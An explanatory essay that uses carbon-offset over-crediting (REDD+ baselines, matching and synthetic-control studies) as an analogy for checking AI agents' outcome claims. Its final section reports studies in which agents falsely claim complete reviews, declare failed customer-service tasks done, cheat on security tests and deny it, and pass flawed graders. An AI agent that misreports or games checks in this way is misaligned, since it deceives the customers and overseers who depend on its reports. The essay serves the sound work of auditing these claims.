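# What carbon offset over-crediting teaches about verifying AI agents' results

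## How a forest carbon credit is calculated, and how an agent's result is counted

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Credits for preventing deforestation make up nearly a quarter of the voluntary market, where no law requires anyone to buy, according to *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025). The projects that sell them are called REDD+ projects, from "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". Their credits are based on the difference between the forest standing today and the forest that would be standing if nobody had paid. Independent studies have found that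 many projects overstated this difference several times over.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser, code editor or customer database, to work towards a given goal over many steps. Some of its results can be counted, such as enquiries resolved or software faults repaired. An outcome claim is a statement by an agent or its supplier that the agent achieved a countable result. Before a customer pays or reduces supervision based on an outcome claim, they have to decide how much of the claimed number to believe.

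### Who does what in a carbon market

A carbon-crediting programme sets the rules. One of the largest is the Verified Carbon Standard, run by the non-profit Verra. Under Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025), the developer (Verra's term is "project proponent") controls the project and writes the documents that describe it. A forest project may pay for patrols or help local farmers change their methods. An outside auditor, which must be accredited, checks the documents. A registry records who owns each credit. Buyers pay for the credits, sometimes through brokers. Verra writes the rules, keeps the registry and reviews the auditors' work, but neither develops projects nor audits them. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) notes that the developer generally hires the auditor.

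Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* (2025) sets out the order of events. A project first appears on a public list. Once the developer has hired an auditor, the public has 30 days to comment on the full project description, and the auditor validates the plan by checking it, including its baseline, against the programme's rules. If Verra accepts the outcome, it registers the project.

The developer then monitors the forest for a period and reports on it, and an auditor carries out verification. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality criteria for credits, describes verification in its *Definitions* (2024) as a periodic, independent evaluation after the fact. Verra reviews the request for credits, collects a levy and deposits the credits, each with its own serial number, in the developer's account. The developer can then sell them. A buyer that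 wants to count a credit towards its own climate target retires it, which permanently removes it from circulation.

Validation mostly assesses a forecast before the period in question (ex ante), while verification checks the record afterwards (ex post). Verra's *VCS Standard* requires REDD+ developers to reassess their baseline forecast every five years, or at the interval set by their method if the baseline comes from regional data. At verifications between those dates, an auditor compares the forest's record with the existing baseline. These rules are from the fifth edition, published in December 2025, but parts of the previous edition stay active until July 2027, according to Verra's *VCS Program Details*.

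### The crediting formula

Without its technical detail, the calculation fits on one line:

credits = (baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage) × (1 − buffer share)

Baseline emissions are an estimate of what the forest would have released without the project. Project emissions are what it actually released. Leakage is the extra emissions the project caused elsewhere, for example because the people clearing land moved to nearby land. The buffer share is the fraction of credits that the developer must put into a common reserve, the buffer pool, instead of selling, to cover losses from later fires and clearing.

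The bracket matches the equation for net reductions in Verra's *Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024), the module that developers now have to apply to forests at risk of unplanned clearing. Each term in that equation is a long sum. The developer divides the forest into types, works out the carbon lost per hectare of each type, adds emissions from burning and fuel where these are significant, and repeats this for every year. For leakage, the developer monitors a belt of forest around the project, estimates how much clearing moved farther away, and adds effects on timber markets and any emissions from the project's own measures to prevent leakage. If the leakage from displaced clearing is below zero, the module sets it to zero, so a project earns no extra credits when less forest is cleared nearby than expected. The buffer share is a percentage taken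 from the project's risk report, which Verra applies to the net reductions.

Some of these terms are easier to measure than others. Satellite images and field plots show what the forest lost. Leakage can be partly observed near the project, but estimating it becomes guesswork farther away. Nobody can measure baseline emissions, because they describe a scenario without the project, which did not happen. What would actually have happened without the project is called the counterfactual. The baseline is a stated estimate of the counterfactual and can be very wrong.

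Until recently, each developer set its own baseline. In the newer method, contractors working for Verra map the risk of clearing across a whole region and assign each project its share of the expected loss. The developer still chooses the figures for carbon per hectare. The first credits under this method were close to being issued in April 2026, according to *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by the ratings firm Calyx Global.

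### An example with invented numbers

A project protects 10,000 hectares of forest. Its baseline, the loss expected without the project, is 1.0% a year, or 100 hectares. At the end of the year, satellite images accurately show a loss of 0.2%, or 20 hectares. The project claims to have saved the difference, 80 hectares.

Suppose, though, that the forest would have lost only 0.3% without the project, perhaps because the new road assumed in the baseline was never going to be built. Then it would have lost 30 hectares but actually lost 20, so the project saved 10. The claim is eight times too large, although every observed figure in it is correct.

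At 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, the claimed reduction is 40,000 tonnes and the real one is 5,000. To convert these to credits, we assume leakage of 5% of the reduction and a buffer share of 20%. The project's own figures give (50,000 − 10,000 − 2,000) × 0.8 = 30,400 credits for sale, with another 7,600 in the buffer pool. Using the true counterfactual instead of the baseline gives (15,000 − 10,000 − 250) × 0.8 = 3,800, so 26,600 of the credits for sale represent no reduction. The deductions shrink both results by the same proportion, so the project still gets eight times as many credits as it should.

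Over-crediting is issuing more credit than the additional result justifies. The usual measure is the over-crediting ratio, which is the claimed effect divided by an independent estimate of the effect. Here the ratio is 8. This example assumes the true effect is known, but with a real forest, an outside researcher also has to estimate the counterfactual, and that estimate has its own errors.

The ratio is very sensitive to the true counterfactual, which nobody can observe. In the table below, only the counterfactual changes, while the baseline stays at 1.0% and the observed loss at 0.2%.

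| True loss without the project | Hectares really saved | Tonnes really saved, before deductions | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 80 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 0.6% | 40 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 0.3% | 10 | 5,000 | 8 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | no finite value |

An error in the baseline produces a proportionally larger error in the credits. A baseline of 1.0% is a little over three times the true 0.3%, but it yields eight times the correct number of credits because the same 20 hectares of observed loss are subtracted from both. The error grows as the true counterfactual loss gets closer to the observed loss, and the two are very close in a forest that was never in much danger.

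### Setting an agent a number, and counting what comes back

A company that deploys an agent can set a numerical target in its instructions, such as closing 80% of customer enquiries without passing them to staff. It can also sign a contract that pays the supplier for each closed case. Often, developers have already rewarded the model during training for scoring higher on a set of tasks.

The easiest way to count an agent's result is to use the agent's own report, either a closing message that the work is finished or a log that the agent fills in as it goes. Many systems add a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a task counts as done. For software, the grader is often a set of automated tests. For a conversation, it may be a second model that reads the transcript against a list of criteria. A company can also look at a business metric that it keeps for its own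 purposes, such as refunds paid or repeat calls. Such a metric is usually closer to what the company cares about, but many things besides the agent affect it.

In an invented case with the same proportions as the forest, a retailer's agent receives 10,000 enquiries in a month and closes 8,000 of them without staff. The log is accurate. But the retailer already had a searchable help page, and 7,000 of those customers would have found their answer there. The agent therefore added 1,000 resolved enquiries, an eighth of the count. The retailer never recorded a baseline, so there was none to inflate. Reporting only the count amounts to using a baseline of zero, which credits the agent with all 8,000.

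### Four terms for both cases

A result has additionality if it would not have occurred without the project or the agent. If a landowner is paid to spare trees that no logger could have reached, the payment has no additional effect. West and colleagues doubt that many projects in remote areas protect forest at real risk. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) uses the term "free-rider" for an activity that needed no carbon money but earns credits anyway. The retailer's 7,000 help-page customers are a similar case, because the agent's log counts them as its results even though those results would have occurred without it.

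Leakage is harm or cost that a project or agent shifts outside the measured area. ICVCM distinguishes activity-shifting leakage from market leakage. In the first, for example, farmers kept out of one valley clear the next. In the second, one forest supplies less timber, so more trees are felled elsewhere to meet the same demand. Similarly, if an agent closes chats too quickly, customers may ring the call centre instead, and the extra work may be recorded in another department's figures or not at all.

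Permanence means that a result lasts as long as claimed. In Indonesia, fires that began in August 2026 have burned more than a quarter of Rimba Raya, one of the world's largest offset projects, according to an analysis by the research group CarbonPlan cited in *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned* (Lang, 2026). The loss of a result that has already earned credit is called a reversal. Verra counts a fire as a reversal only if the project's net result for the whole verification period is negative. Verra then cancels credits from the buffer pool to cover the loss, and the credits already sold stay valid. For an agent, the periods are much shorter. A software repair can pass its tests on Monday and fail on Friday, when the next release changes the code around it. A customer whose case the agent closed may write again two weeks later with the same problem.

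Verification means checking the claim, and the verifier is whoever does the checking. For a forest project, an accredited auditor checks the maps, field measurements and arithmetic. For the retailer, the verifier might be an outside firm that samples closed enquiries and asks the customers whether they got what they needed. If the supplier built the grader and bills by its score, the grader's verdict is part of the claim, and someone else still has to verify it.

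### What the two systems share

With both forest credits and agent results, the claimant gains from a larger number, and nobody can observe everything that goes into it. West and colleagues point out that a forest project can claim more credits when its baseline assumes a more catastrophic future. Romm and colleagues note that a buyer can't test a carbon credit in a laboratory, as one can test the strength of steel. An agent supplier that charges per closed case gains from a higher count, much as a forest project's developer gains from a worse baseline. The agent itself isn't paid, but training that rewards high scores favours whatever behaviour produces them, including behaviour that satisfies the grader without helping anyone.

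None of this requires fraud. In the forest example, everyone truthfully reported what they saw. A developer who chooses the more pessimistic of two plausible forecasts in good faith can make the same eightfold claim.

The comparison is only an analogy, and no published work seems to develop it at length. It may hold at one step of an audit and fail at the next. Nobody can both protect a forest and leave it unprotected in the same year, but a company can randomly assign some enquiries to staff instead of the agent and compare the results. However, any researcher with satellite images can measure a forest again, while an agent's logs are usually held by the company that runs or sells it. A fault in forest credits is therefore a reason to look for the same fault in agents' results, but only evidence about agents can show whether it is there.

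## How far forest credits overstated their effect, and why

Outside researchers estimate a forest's counterfactual by looking at land that had no project. Conservation projects tend to be in remote places, where people clear less forest anyway, so comparing them with the average forest in the same country would make them look more effective than they are. Remoteness is a confounder, meaning it affects both where projects are and how much forest disappears. To deal with confounders, researchers use two methods, matching and synthetic control, to look for comparison land that resembles the project in everything that drives clearing.

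### Matching

Matching compares many small pieces of land. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, used a version called PACT (Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne). They sampled squares of 30 by 30 metres across each project. For each one, they looked for unprotected squares in the same country and ecological region whose forest was in the same condition when the project began and five and ten years earlier. They then chose the square closest in elevation, slope, travel time and surrounding forest cover. They excluded land within 5 kilometres of any REDD+ project, where leakage could have distorted the comparison.

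They then compared the averages of the two sets of squares and discarded any pair of sets whose averages differed noticeably. They measured how much forest each remaining set lost after the project began. The loss on the matched squares is the estimated counterfactual. They repeated this with 100 random samples and averaged the results.

### Synthetic control

Synthetic control compares the whole project area, as one unit, with a weighted mix of a few large unprotected areas, called donors. The weights add up to one, and the researcher chooses them so that the mix lost forest at the same pace as the project area in the years before the project. The weights then stay fixed, and the mix's forest loss after the project begins is used to estimate what the project area would have lost without the project.

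Here is an invented example, in hectares lost per year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First project year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Donor B | 18 | 20 | 22 | 15 |
| Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Project area | 10 | 12 | 14 | 7 |

The mix matches the project area exactly for three years. In the fourth year the government starts enforcing its forest laws, and both donors lose less forest. The mix loses 9 hectares and the project area loses 7, so the project saved 2. A developer who had extended the old trend would have forecast a loss of 16 hectares and claimed to have saved 9.

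In practice the fit is never this good, so researchers test it. West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, built their mixes from rural properties in Brazil's land register. They fitted the weights on the earlier pre-project years and checked whether the mix also tracked the later ones, which it did reasonably well for 10 of 12 projects. They also ran placebo tests, treating unprotected properties as if they were projects and building a synthetic control for each. Any "effect" found there is noise, and a real project's effect has to be larger than that noise.

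Both methods use observations of the comparison land made after the project started, so they pick up changes in crop prices or law enforcement that a forecast would miss. But both can fail if the project land differs from the comparison land in an important way that the researchers didn't measure.

### What the evaluations found

Only one of the 12 Brazilian projects reduced deforestation by more than the placebo tests could explain, and West and colleagues estimated that nearly 40% of even that project's credits might not be additional. A later study, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), applied the method to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. Some projects had several sites, and the researchers kept the 26 sites for which they could build a good enough comparison. Six of those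 sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for the researchers to check their credits against the synthetic controls. The developers of those 18 projects had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, and the synthetic controls supported 5.5 million, or 6.2%.

In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (2025), Tang, Yang and colleagues also used synthetic control to study 52 projects in 12 countries. They found more benefit than earlier studies had, but still estimated that real reductions backed only 13.2% of tradable credits. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, 21 of the 66 project units lost significantly less forest than their controls, and 11 lost more. In Colombia, most projects had claimed a deforestation risk more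 than ten times the researchers' estimate.

Matching gives a more favorable estimate of the projects' effect, but it still shows that they were over-credited. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared 40 projects in nine countries with matched land and found 47% less deforestation in the projects' first five years. The reductions were small in absolute terms because most of the forests were losing little to begin with. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) reworked the analysis with larger plots and nine estimators, and the average effect hardly changed. It estimated that the 23 projects with comparable figures had prevented about 31,800 hectares of deforestation, whereas the projects had claimed about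 123,100 hectares, or 3.9 times as much.

Other kinds of carbon projects also overstated their effect. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had issued almost a billion tonnes of credits. They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 11% for efficient cookstoves, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making another industrial chemical. They found no statistically significant reduction for wind power or for changes in how companies manage forests for timber.

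The table turns the forest results into over-crediting ratios.

| Evaluation | What the researchers compared | Share supported | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2023) | Credits that developers expected, 18 projects | 6.2% | 16 |
| Tang and colleagues | Tradable credits | 13.2% | 7.6 |
| Probst and colleagues | Avoided-deforestation credits, pooled from several studies | 25% | 4 |
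| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026) | Hectares claimed in certified reports, 23 projects | 26% | 3.9 |

The ratios differ partly because they are based on different claims. Developers usually expect more credits early on than they end up with. The 18 projects had issued 62 million credits by November 2021. The 5.5 million real credits would be about 9% of that total, which lowers the ratio from 16 to about 11.

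### Most projects worked, and most claimed too much

Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations: the two studies by West's group, the two by Guizar-Coutiño's, the one by Tang's, and their own, which used PACT. The evaluations covered 44 projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. For each project, the team averaged the available estimates of avoided deforestation and compared the average with the certified claim.

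On these averages, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation. The other eight lost more forest than their comparison land, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of them. Only 12 of the 42 projects with more than one estimate had a statistically significant reduction, and 32 of the 42 had claimed significantly more than the estimates supported.

Swinfield and colleagues found a mean over-crediting ratio of 4.1 per project, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 7.0. Over all the avoided deforestation that the projects claimed, the ratio was 10.7, with an interval from 5.4 to 26.5. The first figure averages the projects' ratios, counting each project equally. It excludes projects with a negative estimated effect, for which a ratio would be meaningless. The second divides the sum of all claims by the sum of all estimated effects, including the negative ones.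 Large projects therefore count for more, and projects that lost extra forest reduce the sum of the estimates, which raises the ratio.

So a project can work and still be heavily over-credited. In the 17 projects that Swinfield and colleagues examined most closely, the median estimated saving was 0.18% of the forest a year, while the median certified saving was 0.95%. A visitor to these projects might well see patrols at work and less clearing than on similar land elsewhere, but that wouldn't justify the number of credits. The retailer's agent is in the same position, with 8,000 enquiries in its log but only 1,000 really added. It seems fair to infer that a successful trial of an agent doesn't confirm that its count is accurate, and that an agent with an inflated count may still be useful.

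The difference between 4.1 and 10.7 also shows how unevenly the excess was spread. Without the nine largest issuers, the over-crediting ratio fell to around 4.0. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in their smaller sample, where two of the 23 projects made up about half of the claimed area.

An invented portfolio of ten projects shows how this happens. Nine of them each claim to save 1,000 hectares but save 250, a ratio of 4. The tenth claims 30,000 and saves 1,000, a ratio of 30. The ten ratios average 6.6, but the whole portfolio claims 39,000 hectares and saves 3,250, a ratio of 12. The tenth project accounts for 81% of the overstated hectares. An auditor who checks three projects at random has a 70% chance of missing it and reporting a ratio of 4.

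A company with many agents, or many suppliers of agents, could have the same problem if a few of them make most of the claims. The forest evidence can't show whether they do. But sorting claims by size takes little work, and an auditor can then check the largest first and sample the rest.

### Where the excess came from

Developers of these early projects built a baseline in two steps. First, they chose a reference area, which was supposed to face the same pressures as the project, and measured how much forest it had lost. Then they used a model to forecast how much forest the project area would lose. Either step could raise the baseline, and so could the maps they used to measure forest loss.

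Swinfield and colleagues tried to separate these causes for the 17 projects with enough data. They started with their own estimate, which took every measurement from one independent satellite map, and replaced its parts one at a time with the developers' versions until they reached the certified claim. Their estimate was 0.18% a year and the certified claim was 0.95%, a gap of 0.77 percentage points.

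| Change made at each step | Median avoided deforestation afterwards, % a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: matched land and the independent map | 0.18 | |
| Use the developers' measurements of loss inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Replace the matched land with the developers' reference areas | 0.64 | +57% |
| Scale down loss in the reference areas to allow for the developers' maps | 0.35 | −37% |
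| Use the certified baseline, which adds the forecast | 0.95 | +78% |

The reference areas contributed much more to the overstatement than measurement inside the projects did, because they were easier to reach and had already lost more of their forest. One Peruvian project was on average more than 25 hours' travel from healthcare, compared with about 14 hours for its reference area right next to it. The researchers used travel time to healthcare as a stand-in for access to markets. At the start of the periods compared, forest covered 95% of the project and 78% of the reference area. For 82% of the projects, the reference area included places easier to reach than anywhere inside the project.

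The developers' maps generally showed less clearing inside the projects than the independent map did, with a median ratio of 0.58. If their maps also missed clearing in the reference areas, the forecasts started from a lower rate of past loss than the independent map suggests, which would have made the baselines smaller. In that case, the forecasts must have added more than it first appears, because the certified baselines were still very high.

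The three positive shares add up to 137%, and the correction of −37% brings the total to 100%. So it would be wrong to say that forecasting caused 78% of the over-crediting and that reference areas caused most of the rest.

The correction also rests on an assumption. Project documents didn't report deforestation in the reference areas, so Swinfield and colleagues applied the ratio of 0.58 from inside the projects. Without the correction, forecasting would account for about 40% of the gap instead of 78%. Forecasting's share was never measured separately; it is whatever remains after the other steps, so it includes their errors.

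Both shares also depend on the order of the steps. They would have been smaller if the researchers had scaled for the maps before bringing in the reference areas, because they would have applied to lower rates of loss. The 57% may also partly reflect changes over time, because the researchers measured loss in the reference areas during the earlier reference period but on the matched land during the project.

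With only 17 projects, most of the individual effects weren't statistically significant. The reference areas lost 0.69% a year and the matched land 0.41%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The decomposition gives good reason to think that the reference areas and the forecasts both inflated the baselines and that measurement inside the projects did not, but we can't tell from it whether the reference areas or the forecasts inflated them more.

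In Brazil, developers mostly assumed that past deforestation would continue, but from 2004 to 2012 the government sharply reduced it across the Amazon. The projects therefore received credit for part of the government's success. West and colleagues found no comparable fall in the six countries of their 2023 study, but the baselines there were still too high. They suggested that developers had extrapolated from periods of alarming deforestation, that rules fixing a baseline for ten years discouraged corrections, and that some developers may have inflated baselines to sell more credits. Developers could also choose among several approved methods.

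Some of the models had little predictive power. West and colleagues (2025) cite an examination of nine projects whose simulations had been scored from 0 to 100% on how well they reproduced past deforestation. The best scored 11.7%, and three scored below 1%.

### The industry's objections

The most detailed rebuttal of the 2023 study by West's group is *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), in which Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues call for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for the company Space Intelligence, and one belonged to an advisory group at Verra. West's group doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but later studies bear on most of the objections.

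One objection is that the global forest map in the study misses too much clearing. Suppose a map detects a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *f* of standing forest as cleared. A site of *A* hectares that lost *D* hectares of forest then shows a loss of *f*(*A* − *D*) + *dD*. When we subtract the project's mapped loss from that of an equally large control site, the term *fA* cancels, and the difference on the map is the true difference multiplied by (*d* − *f*).

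For drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, Mitchard and colleagues take *d* = 0.19 and *f* = 0.08 from an earlier study. With those values, a true saving of 80 hectares would appear as 9. For wet tropical forest, the map's makers give *d* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.002, and the same saving would appear as 66. The objection could therefore overturn the result in the dry regions. In rainforest, correcting for the map's errors raises the estimated benefit by about a fifth, far too little to explain ratios of 4 or more.

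Swinfield and colleagues compared developers' maps of 36 projects with another map, the European Union's record of change in tropical moist forests. The EU map showed more deforestation inside the projects, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17% on the developers' maps. The difference was no longer significant when the team used a broader definition of forest and counted only lasting clearance. Either way, the EU map didn't miss clearing that the developers' maps showed. But it isn't the map that Mitchard and colleagues criticised, and it covers only moist forest, so the doubt about dry African woodland remains.

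Mitchard and colleagues also argue that the synthetic controls were poor comparisons. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four donor areas were in savanna woodland. None of the four lay in a logging concession, although the project had aimed to stop one from becoming active. When they applied two stricter tests of fit, 24 of 30 project areas failed at least one. When they removed one filter from the procedure for choosing donors, the result changed sign for seven project areas. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

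This is a serious weakness in any estimate for a single project. Verra found another sign of it in a technical review of the early studies. Of the same 12 Brazilian projects, West's group found that a third had less deforestation than their controls, while Guizar-Coutiño's group found that 92% did. A buyer can't learn from one synthetic control whether a particular project is over-credited threefold or tenfold.

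But the overall finding doesn't depend on synthetic control. Mitchard and colleagues suggest matching small pieces of land as a better method, and Verra rated the 2022 matching study as mostly reliable. The 2026 analysis by Guizar-Coutiño's group used matching on the same set of projects and still produced a ratio of 3.9. It also used the savings in certified reports, which addresses Verra's complaint that critics compared real results with developers' early predictions.

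Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. West's group had compared its estimates with expected credits instead of issued ones, and had counted deforestation from before the projects in the wrong place. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% (the figure in the version they criticised) to 9.8%, which is still about ten credits for every tonne of emissions actually avoided.

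Verra raises another objection, which applies to every method that relies on comparison land. It argues that developers choose forests because those forests face a real threat, one that is visible on the ground but not in satellite images. If so, land that looks the same on a map was safer than the project land, and researchers have underestimated what the project prevented.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026) tested how strong such a hidden threat would have to be for the projects' claims to be right. They compared it with travel time to the nearest urban centre, the strongest confounder they could measure. Five of the 23 projects had claimed less than the estimate to begin with. If an unmeasured factor were as closely linked as travel time to both project location and deforestation, the number whose claims could be right would rise to 10. A factor twice as strong would raise it to 15,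 and one three times as strong to 17, but even that wouldn't be enough for the projects with the largest gaps.

The title of their paper is a little too confident, since a strong enough hidden factor could justify most of the projects' claims. But nobody has identified one, and it would need to have a larger effect than remoteness, which is already known to strongly affect where people clear forest. Even then, it would not explain the worst claims, which matter most for the total.

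The six evaluations are also not fully independent of one another. West and Guizar-Coutiño are co-authors of the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, so only the study by Tang's group came from a separate team. Swinfield and colleagues also propose PACT as one possible basis for issuing credits in future. But Tang's group reached a similar conclusion, as did the ratings firm Calyx Global, which wrote in *The REDD controversy*, a response to Mitchard and colleagues, that most projects overestimate their impact and that the real argument is over how much.

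### Claims that held up

Some projects claimed no more than they achieved. Swinfield and colleagues found three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, whose estimated savings were larger than their claims. West and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 study by Malan and colleagues, of a project in Sierra Leone, as an exception to the general finding that benefits were exaggerated. Dividing every project's credits by 4 or by 11 would therefore punish careful developers, and would still leave the worst claims much too high.

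A sound baseline doesn't guarantee a successful project either. The Suruí project, in an indigenous territory in Brazil, built its baseline from a model that drew on local people's knowledge. It was the only one of the 12 Brazilian projects whose baseline forest loss was lower than the loss in its synthetic control. But the project couldn't keep illegal loggers and miners out, and the territory lost more forest than most of the other project areas.

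## Checking that the agent did what it reports

Measurement errors inside forest projects added almost nothing to the over-crediting, so an auditor who repeated the measurements would have found little wrong. Measurement is a bigger problem for efficient cookstove projects, which earn credits for the wood that households no longer burn. Developers of these projects have to know how often people cook on the new stove and whether they still use the old one, and many find out by asking the households.

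*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) estimated that the stove projects it sampled received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. Under the one method that measures fuel use directly, the ratio was 1.5. Better measurement explains only part of that difference. The largest source of error was an assumption about how much of the wood came from forest that doesn't grow back, and exaggerated stove use contributed less.

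Checking an agent's work is more like checking a cookstove project than a forest project, because buyers mostly rely on somebody's account of what happened in the kitchen or in the agent's session. So the auditor starts by comparing the agent's claim with evidence that the agent didn't write. The agent's report may contradict the log of its actions, or it may contradict the end state, for example when the agent reports a refund that isn't in the shop's database. The grader may also wrongly confirm the agent's report that the work is done.

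### Reports that contradict the agent's own log

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a test made up of five long but feasible review tasks. The agent had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud configuration, or decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files for each task were short enough for every model to process at once. The instructions did not pressure the agent to cheat, and they asked it to report how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

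The researchers used the recorded tool calls to work out which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. A model judge then compared each agent's final message and written report with the list of unopened files.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the unopened files in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Even if agents had claimed a complete review in every run where they did open all the files, more than half of all such claims would have been false.

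Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that opened every file. The difference came from skipped reading, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that someone had to look again. Even a truthful claim to have opened every file is weak evidence of a good review, because agents that did so still missed almost a third of the defects.

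In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues told agents to divide the work among subagents. The agents then opened more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they hid that fact in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers made the file collections larger and more tangled partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Serious cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analysed 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. This figure counts only severe cases among sessions of every kind, while the higher one counts any undisclosed gap in a long review. A company would have to measure its own rate, which probably lies somewhere between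 them.

Asking the agent afterwards won't settle whether it did what it reports. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Reports that contradict the end state

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls it a "false success" when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts the claim. The study covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which a program compares the final database with what the task required. The agents, built on eight models, failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent told the customer the job was done.

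The share was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may report more accurately when the other party can see what happened, but the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 cases, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. On a second benchmark, with older models such as GPT-4o, agents reported success in 76% of the failed runs in which they gave an explicit verdict.

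Many companies would hand this check to a second model that reads the transcript. Advani tried five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. The usual score is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. None of the judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they treated confident closing language as evidence of success.

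A much simpler program, trained on the words that appear in false and real successes, scored 0.83 on tasks it wasn't trained on. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. However, half of the conversations they reviewed would be false alarms, and the score fell to about 0.69 when the program was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges are now old models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

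Most of the percentages in this research are shares of failures, but a buyer sees only the agent's claims and needs to know what share of them is false. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports both shares for two agents that controlled robot arms in 30 simulated tasks. The agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 declared 94.6% of its attempts complete, and 26.0% of those claims were false. In 100 attempts, that is about 95 claims, 70 true and 25 false. About 30 attempts failed, so the false claims are 26% of the claims but 82% of the failures.

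The claimed total was therefore about 1.35 times the true one. For the other agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, the ratio was 1.28. In Advani's customer-service conversations it would be about 1.08, assuming every agent that succeeded reported it. These ratios are small compared with those for forests, but they don't yet include a baseline, and an error in the count multiplies the error from ignoring the baseline. If a count is 1.35 times the true one and only one in eight of the real results is additional, as with the retailer's enquiries, the over-crediting ratio is 10.8.

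Bai and colleagues also gave a fresh model only the last camera images the agent had received before declaring the task complete. The fresh model recognised 70% of the Claude-based agent's false claims and 81% of the other agent's. In the second case, it was the same model as the agent, but without the history of the attempt. The agents had usually declared success without looking again. Models seem to judge an end state better from images of it than from an account of it, but these detection rates don't account for false alarms, so they can't be compared directly with Advani's scores.

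### Graders that pass bad work

Both of those studies rely on a program to determine what really happened, and such programs have faults too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks by running work of known quality through them. The work varied by benchmark and included the reference solution, an empty attempt, near-misses that left out a step or got one value wrong, and harmless variations that should still pass. The table shows how many tasks had a defect that these tests could demonstrate.

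| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a defective grader | The defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 57 (39%) | Accepts a near-miss, or finds no difference in the database when the agent does nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Gives full marks to the reference solution with a piece removed |
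| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 (14%) | Changes its verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 (18%) | Accepts a corrupted output |
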